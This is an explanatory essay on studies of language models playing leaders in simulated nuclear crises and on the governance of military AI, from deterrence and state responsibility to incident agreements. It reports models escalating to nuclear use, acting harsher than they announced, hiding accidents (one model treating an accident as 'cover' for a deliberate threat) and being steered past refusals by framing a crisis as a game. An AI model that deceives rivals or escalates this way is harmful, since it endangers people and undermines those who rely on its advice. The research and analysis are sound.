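Researchers have had language models play national leaders or their advisers in simulated crises, given them a list of possible actions and recorded which ones they picked. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, whereas experts with a decade of experience in national security are hard to assemble for a wargame.

Such a study measures which action a model selects. When a model picks a nuclear strike from a list and writes an explanation of why it is worth the risk, the result is close to deliberate escalation, with a machine in the leader's place. The pricing programs behind the $23 million book about flies were different, because neither program's rule was designed to reach that price. A simulation can show that a model threatens too readily, and an armed force could then use another model, but this is little evidence about whether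 two restrained systems would escalate against each other. Games in which two models play each other and some moves go wrong by accident provide the most relevant evidence on unchosen escalation.

### The experiments of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that every model escalated at first, that none de-escalated over the course of a game, and that the escalation followed no predictable pattern. The model that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the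 only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and its developers train it to give more of the kind the raters prefer.

*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, added a comparison with national security experts in a simulated crisis that had no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the researchers changed details of the scenario.

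### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer and more elaborate game, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and widely covered by newspapers and technology sites. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

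On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced a *signal* (what it said it would do) and chose an *action*, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see.

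The side that took the harsher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring also favoured a side that was willing to use one. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model picked any of them. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but under these rules a side that conceded while its rival pressed on could expect to lose territory. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

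Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced on nearly three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder, but at the nuclear levels 60 to 70 per cent of its actions were harsher than it had announced.

Deadlines seem to have affected GPT-5.2 the most. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. The other nine were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. This could be luck, since a split that uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time if deadlines made no difference. The difference in its escalation is harder to attribute to luck. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six open-ended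 games and in all eight with a deadline, counting its game against itself twice. Chance would produce that split about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, each model was told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". None of the open-ended games used that scenario.

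Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test gives mixed results here. In a scenario about alliance credibility, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Replacing the players therefore made a large difference, although each pairing played only one game. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the deadline games, which suggests that the situation mattered too.

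### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

Payne's paper distinguishes several levels of nuclear action. *Nuclear signalling* includes warnings, alerts and moving weapons forward. *Tactical use* means a limited nuclear strike, for example on a military target. *All-out* or *strategic nuclear war* means an attack on the capital and population centres. The percentages below are shares of the 14 sides each model played.

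| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Threats against cities or higher | All-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press accounts disagree about what the headline figure of 95 per cent measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports it as the share of games in which models used nuclear weapons. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling and threats. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both versions within a few sentences, and wrongly attributes Gemini's 79 per cent figure for tactical use to GPT-5.2.

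The confusion starts in the paper, which gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which *both* sides signalled and also as the share in which at least one side reached tactical use. Both figures can be right. Only one of the 42 sides never signalled, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also counts 20 games with at least one tactical weapon, and the exception would be GPT-5.2's quiet game against itself.

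The count of tactical use may still be too high because it seems to include every action with a score of 450 or more. Two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities, and a side could go straight to one without firing anything. In one case, Claude's stated reason for choosing the threat at 850 was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* adds that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

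All-out war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 reached it without choosing it.

### Accidents that no model admitted

In Payne's game, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing any action at the nuclear level, from signalling upwards, with an action one to three rungs higher on the ladder. The side that had moved learned that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the harsher action.

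In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, the rung just below all-out war, and an accident raised it to all-out war. In another, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident raised them three rungs to an attack on cities. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals count both wars as GPT-5.2's behaviour. The objection is fair. Payne's main text explains the accidents clearly, but some of his footnotes still say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war.

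Accidents occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The simulation's settings determined this frequency, so it isn't evidence of how often real forces have accidents. If each side takes ten nuclear-level actions in a game, and each action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, 88 per cent of games will have at least one accident. Every accident in the simulation also made the crisis worse, whereas a real fault can just as well stop a missile from launching.

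The prompts invited the models to consider telling the rival about an accident, but no model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover" for a nuclear threat it was about to make on purpose. Rivals took the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias".

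In RAND's terms, the replacement action is accidental escalation, and a reply to it is deliberate escalation based on an error. In 1979, officers avoided deliberate escalation by checking the radars before acting on a false alarm. Payne's models had no second sensor to check, and only their rival could have given them an explanation.

Payne seems a little harsh in calling the models' reading of accidents a "fundamental attribution error", which means explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. At the nuclear levels, at least 60 of every 100 actions by Claude went beyond what it had announced, and accidents can explain only about 15 of those. A rival that assumed these actions were deliberate would have been right about three times in four. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, since a side that had escalated on purpose could have claimed one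 too, and the scoring did not reward honesty.

Governments can also be slow to admit accidents. India took two days to say that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, but its later dismissal of three officers made that claim easier to believe. A model in Payne's game had no comparable way to back up an apology.

### Five answers to the same question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of short questions instead of a long game. The project, by CSIS and the company Scale AI, has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which real country had to decide and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend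 no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Less than 2 per cent of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude's did.

This looks very different from 95 per cent partly because one study counted answers and the other counted games. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If every decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, it would occur at least once in 47 per cent of games. The rate per action in Payne's games was also low. Excluding the last turn of each game, only 28 of roughly 600 actions were at the level of tactical nuclear use or above.

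Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would meet it on only about 44 per cent of prompts. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of the escalation prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

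Suppose a staff officer asks a model such a question once and passes the answer to a commander, who chooses to follow it. Nobody chose which of several possible answers the model gave. If the model recommended a nuclear threat, the threat is deliberate escalation in RAND's terms, even though asking the same question again might have produced advice to hold back.

Consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent. Restraint in a crisis did not always extend to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

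The models' recommendations depended more on which country they advised than on the threats described. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. An earlier study by Jensen and others, described by Elbaum and Panter, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That study used older models and covered more than nuclear choices, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim about which countries models favour.

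### Small changes to the prompt

The language of a prompt can change the answer too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a much starker choice. Each model advises a country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with another country, Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys Beta and wins the contest at once, with no possible retaliation. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

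Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones when Alpha was already far ahead and had no need to launch. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was about to lose, it launched in at least 90 per cent of runs in both languages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was far ahead. But five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

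Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Sonnet had to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Claude's translation of the original prompts can't explain this difference, because the scenario stayed in English. Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English seems to have had a large effect of its own, since Sonnet had launched only 40 per cent of the time without that instruction.

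Sonnet's reasoning mentioned moral concerns or harm to people more often in Japanese than in English, which may be why it launched less often in Japanese. Among the 30 English runs in which Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 that contained moral language and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent notes that the model produces its reasons and its decision together, so this difference can't show that one caused the other. Whatever the cause, two allied headquarters could run the same software in different languages and receive different advice.

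Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tried to reduce escalation. They reran Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral, changing its prompt and its *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Prompting the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, while adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt cut it by only 8 per cent.

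The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that, although it was chosen because it had little safety training and should have been hard to restrain. The instruction also reduced nuclear actions to zero, but there were only about six across ten games to begin with. Conflict still grew over the 14 days under every setting, though more slowly.

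An officer could also use the same technique to make a model more escalatory, by adding fifty words about winning instead of de-escalation, as Touchent did. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Less escalation is not always better advice, since a model that never recommends force would score well on their measure but be useless to a country under invasion.

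### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the design of the test.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 could gain | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent, in English, far ahead | Certain victory with no retaliation | 100% of 30 runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | More territory when time ran out | 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, open-ended | A decisive lead in territory | 1 of 6 games |
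| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no score | Under 2% of answers |

The model seems prone to nuclear war in the first row and nearly harmless in the last. The rules of each test probably explain most of the difference. None of the three studies compared the models with people, and human players might have launched in Touchent's game too, since people readily destroy whole countries in board games.

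Touchent presented the choice as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore describe models playing a game, and might be far lower if the decision looked real. This seriously limits what the experiment shows, but the game setting is partly realistic. Armed forces want language models for wargames, and an officer could easily get around a refusal by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

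Limiting models to a fixed list of options seems to affect their escalation answers less than one might expect. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, and across all subjects the alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or added conditions. Two experts reviewed 40 of these alternatives without knowing which model had written them, and found that most were close to what the same model usually chose. On arms control, however, models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and always proposed cooperating under conditions instead. Their frequent refusals to cooperate with arms control may therefore be partly due to a question that allowed only yes or no.

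No armed force is known to use a language model in the way these experiments do. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let one make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. A model is much more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for a person, and the documents and instructions it is given for that work could change its behaviour. These simulations give the model an accurate account of the crisis and test what it recommends, so they would not have caught the error in the 2026 report on the Chinese ship, where the chatbot got the facts wrong and people decided how to respond.

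Developers have also released several newer versions since Payne tested his three models, as he expected. He reports that the models' styles resembled those of an earlier generation in a different game, which hints that some tendencies last. But Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in most of Payne's games, while Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the test by Jensen and colleagues. Both the model and the test changed, so nobody can tell which made the difference. Rerunning Payne's 21 games with current models would be the simplest way to find out. A second run could let a side prove that an escalation was an accident by accepting a disadvantage, such as pulling back the forces involved, to see whether any model would do so and whether its rival would then hold fire.

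## What governance each kind of risk calls for

Governments can threaten an enemy, test their own weapons or agree on rules with a rival, and each addresses a different cause of escalation. Most rules on military AI so far concern the weapon or the person supervising it, and few concern the relationship between rivals.

### Deterring a deliberate attack

A government that wants to escalate may hope to use automation as an excuse. If a southern drone sinks a northern patrol boat in the strait, the south can blame the software and wait to see how the north responds. The north can make this less tempting by announcing in advance that it will treat any attack by a southern drone as an attack by the southern state, whether a person or the software picked the target.

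The announcement could backfire if the drone malfunctioned, because the north would have to either punish the south for something its government did not intend or look weak. It would be safer for the north to say that it will hold the south responsible for every shot and demand an explanation and compensation, but leave open whether it will use force. This would give up some deterrence. Pakistan took a similar approach in 2022, when it protested about the Indian missile and asked for a joint investigation.

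### Who answers when nobody intended the harm

International law mostly supports holding a state responsible in this way. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed the standard statement of the rules, the Articles on State Responsibility, in 2001. Article 2 defines a state's wrongful act as conduct that breaches one of its international obligations, and it doesn't mention intent. A navy is an organ of the state, so its conduct counts as the state's under Article 4, even when sailors exceed their authority or disobey orders (Article 7).

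The southern government therefore can't escape responsibility just by showing that no official wanted the shot. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply, but not if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A navy that cut its checking time to one second probably did both.

It is harder to say whether the shot broke an obligation, because some obligations depend on what a state knew or meant. Lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken shot can breach the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice decided that the United States had not shown it was the victim of an armed attack by Iran, partly for lack of evidence that anyone had aimed the missile and mines specifically at American ships. On that reasoning, the north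 might have a claim to compensation but no right to fire back in self-defence.

Criminal law is narrower. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so an admiral who was merely reckless would probably not be convicted there. A court-martial at home could still punish him for neglecting his duty.

States have sometimes paid for accidents without settling who was at fault. In 1996, without accepting legal liability, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who had died on Flight 655 nearly eight years earlier. Space law is stricter, since the 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million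 Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million.

Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, an injured state would not have to prove an admiral's intent or a program's objective. It could demand payment instead of taking revenge. The rule would only weakly deter carelessness, because sums like these are small compared with the price of a warship.

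### Bans and the talks in Geneva

A ban acts earlier, on the choice of which weapons a state builds and deploys. The main forum for negotiating a ban is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons on humanitarian grounds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to add a new protocol to the treaty. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that people who use autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest.

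Neither prohibition is meant to ensure crisis stability. A ban on weapons that target people would not affect the drones in the strait, which shoot at other drones. A ban on unpredictable weapons might affect them, provided that "unpredictable" covers how a weapon behaves when interacting with a rival's software as well as on a test range.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group agreed on its report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair described the contents at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. They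 also require that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances. This requirement may be the most useful one for preventing escalation, since an admiral who took it seriously would have to ask how his drones would behave against the south's.

Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and that they removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons.

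On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for negotiations on an instrument on AI weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. The vote is reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), on a website run by a legal group that favours a treaty. A Peruvian ambassador had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the draft within one year.

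The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the review conference in November ran into Saturday morning because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called this a watered-down mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts can still recommend a binding protocol, which any party could then block.

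Some observers and former military officials think states should consider a new process outside the current UN framework, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did something similar when they left the CCW and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such a treaty might well protect civilians by making a weapon disreputable, but it would do little to prevent escalation between two navies in a strait if one of them stayed out.

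### Making accidents rarer

A state can reduce accidents in its own forces without anyone else's agreement. The best-known rule of this kind is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does.

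The directive is more specific about engineering. The armed forces must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service, unless the weapon is exempt or the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need.

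One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft against objects rather than people. A drone that shoots at another drone in self-defence could therefore skip the senior review. This seems reasonable for a patrol over open desert, where a mistake would destroy only a machine, but in a disputed strait a mistake could start a crisis. Under the directive, whether a weapon needs the review depends on its type and target, not on where the navy sends it.

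Testing has limits too. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone fires wrongly less than once in 100,000 encounters, a navy would need about 300,000 encounters without a wrongful shot. Only a simulation can supply that many, and its southern drones would behave as northern engineers expect them to. The tests would therefore be least useful for finding the kind of interaction that led two pricing programs to raise the price of a book to $23 million.

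Pressure for speed may also weaken such rules. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 orders the armed forces to adopt new models within about a month of their public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and sets up a board that can waive requirements Congress has not written into law, including Directive 3000.09. The strategy does not repeal the directive, and the board may never waive it. But the directive is an internal policy, which a defence secretary can change without asking Congress.

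### What a person in the loop can catch

Most governments favour keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the use of force. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that this offers less protection than people suppose, citing the intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The person approving an attack can judge whether it is wise given the facts, but if the facts are wrong, even good judgement may lead to a mistake.

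Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the data's source.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because an outdated entry will mislead all of them if they read the same database as the software. Keating writes that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir changed its targeting system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That should catch some old data, but not an error that nobody has corrected in the intelligence, because the system has nothing to compare it with. A useful second check needs a source that doesn't share the first one's mistakes, such as a recent photograph or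 a telephone call to someone who knows the building.

Such checks take time. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. If ten officers had split the review of these targets over a twelve-hour shift, they would have had about seven minutes for each, long enough to reread a file but probably not to obtain new evidence. Keating also cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system used in Gaza that was wrong as much as a tenth of the time.

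When a weapon must react within a second, nobody can approve each shot. People can still set the standing rule it follows, and any requirement for human control should explicitly include this. An admiral could limit each drone to two shots before it must withdraw and wait for orders, and forbid any automatic reply to a radar signal alone. Someone with political authority should read and sign that rule, because in peacetime it amounts to a decision about how the country may enter a fight.

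"Keep a human in the loop" is too vague to serve as a standard. An inspector general could instead ask whether the person has information that the software didn't supply, how many minutes there are to use it, and what happens to officers who say no. If any of the answers is inadequate, the person can still be blamed afterward but may do little to prevent escalation.

### Why one navy's caution may not be enough

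Suppose northern and southern drones meet 1,000 times a year in the strait. A drone that checks for one second fires wrongly once in 1,000 encounters, and one that checks for ten seconds does so once in 100,000. But in a real fight, the slower drone usually loses. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structural risk.

| Who checks for ten seconds | Wrongful shots a year | Real duels the north wins |
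|---|---|---|
| Neither navy | 2 | 50% |
| The north only | about 1 | 10% |
| Both navies | 0.02, or one in 50 years | 50% |

If only the north slows down, the number of wrongful shots halves, but the north loses most of the real fights. If both navies slow down, wrongful shots nearly disappear and neither navy loses its position. Both would prefer the last row to the first, but neither can get there alone, and each has a reason to cheat once they do.

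A state acting alone can still protect its missiles or make its warning system more reliable. It can also tell a rival which acts it would treat as serious, including whether it counts the loss of a drone as an attack. Such a statement is meant to reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, and the state gives up almost nothing by making it if it is true.

### What the Cold War agreements required

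During the Cuban missile crisis, long messages between Moscow and Washington took many hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the *hotline*. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders could reread a message before replying. The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and American aircraft took off towards the ship from a carrier. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

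The hotline agreement did not specify when either side had to use the line. The superpowers added duties in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which they signed on 30 September 1971. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would immediately notify the other if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Each would also announce in advance any missile test that went beyond its territory in the other's direction.

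The duty to report a warning applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judged that for itself. After the false alarm of November 1979, it was Brezhnev who wrote to Carter to complain. A government can nearly always persuade itself that a mistake it caught in time was never dangerous. Any agreement on AI incidents will have the same weakness unless it lists the events that must be reported, such as an armed drone crossing a border without orders.

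The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with the dangerous ways American and Soviet crews harassed each other on the high seas. Ships shadowing each other had to keep a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, and pilots could not stage mock attacks. The navies agreed on signals, promised to warn of dangerous exercises, and met every year to review each incident.

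By most accounts harassment became rarer afterwards, and the annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But relations between the superpowers also improved for several years after 1972, so the agreement was not the only cause. It also didn't end every confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in what the Soviet Union regarded as its territorial waters, where the agreement did not apply.

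In May 1988 the two governments also agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through permanently staffed centres, so they don't depend on either leader being available. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*), which makes older, more modest agreements like the 1988 one more important.

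The Norwegian rocket of 1995 showed that a notice is useless if it doesn't reach the radar crews. Agreements between India and Pakistan left a different gap. The two countries agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to inform each other at once of accidents with nuclear weapons. The missile that landed near Mian Channu in 2022 was a cruise missile and apparently had no nuclear warhead, so neither agreement covered it.

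### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security. They modeled it on the 1972 agreement and suggested similar rules of the road for autonomous craft, especially at sea and in the air. Their related ideas include markings that show when a vehicle is autonomous, areas that autonomous weapons must not enter, and strict human control over nuclear launches.

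Rules for software have to be more exact than rules for captains. The 1972 agreement could require ships to avoid dangerous manoeuvres because captains could recognise them, but a drone needs a numerical limit, such as a minimum distance. In the strait, the two navies might agree that drones stay 500 metres apart, never point a targeting radar at each other, and turn for home if they lose contact with their operators. After any shot, both fleets would withdraw ten kilometres and the two headquarters would speak within an hour.

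Such an agreement could also stop exchanges that grow because neither designer knows the other's rule. Suppose both navies promise to answer an attack with at most half as many drones as attacked them. If the south starts with ten, it will send at most about 13 in total before the exchange dies out, or about 14 if both sides overcount the attacking drones by a tenth. In the earlier example, where the northern factor was 0.9 and the southern one 1.05, the south sent about 180 before the exchange died out.

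For nuclear forces, Daryl Kimball suggests in an Arms Control Today editorial that states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. These resemble the pause that stopped futures trading during the 2010 flash crash, except that each state would have to trust the other's firebreak. Kimball also wants nuclear states to abandon postures that require prompt retaliation. That would help even if the software worked perfectly, because it would let leaders wait.

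### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country was known to be planning otherwise, so they gave up little by making the promise. It covers the decision itself but not what shapes it, such as warning software and the options an AI system presents to a president. It would rule out an automated nuclear threat of the kind that British members of parliament found convincing, but it provides for no inspections and has no agreed definition of human control.

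The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI in non-binding resolutions. The first, adopted in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to such systems and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Another, adopted in late 2025, addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

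Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, officers and researchers since 2019. In 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, reported that participants in the early rounds had discussed making some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and adjusting the amount of human oversight to the stakes. The group has also worked on a shared glossary, which matters because two governments could sign the same ban and mean almost entirely different weapons. In 2018 China proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that covered only systems nobody could switch off once they had started. That definition would exclude the drones in the strait.

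AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on what it calls "super intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Greek news site InfoCom pointed out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

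The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were mostly thinking of software agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had at Hugging Face. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything involving nuclear command should reach the two leaders quickly.

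The channel still seems to have been under construction in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke about it in New York on 10 November, the date given in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Later that month, according to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders.

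None of these accounts makes clear whether the channel will cover military accidents. If a software fault caused an American drone to fire on a Chinese ship, it would matter a great deal whether the officer at the other end had authority to speak for the armed forces. A channel also doesn't guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. A duty to answer within a fixed time may be more useful than a better communications link.

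### Checking a promise, and checking an excuse

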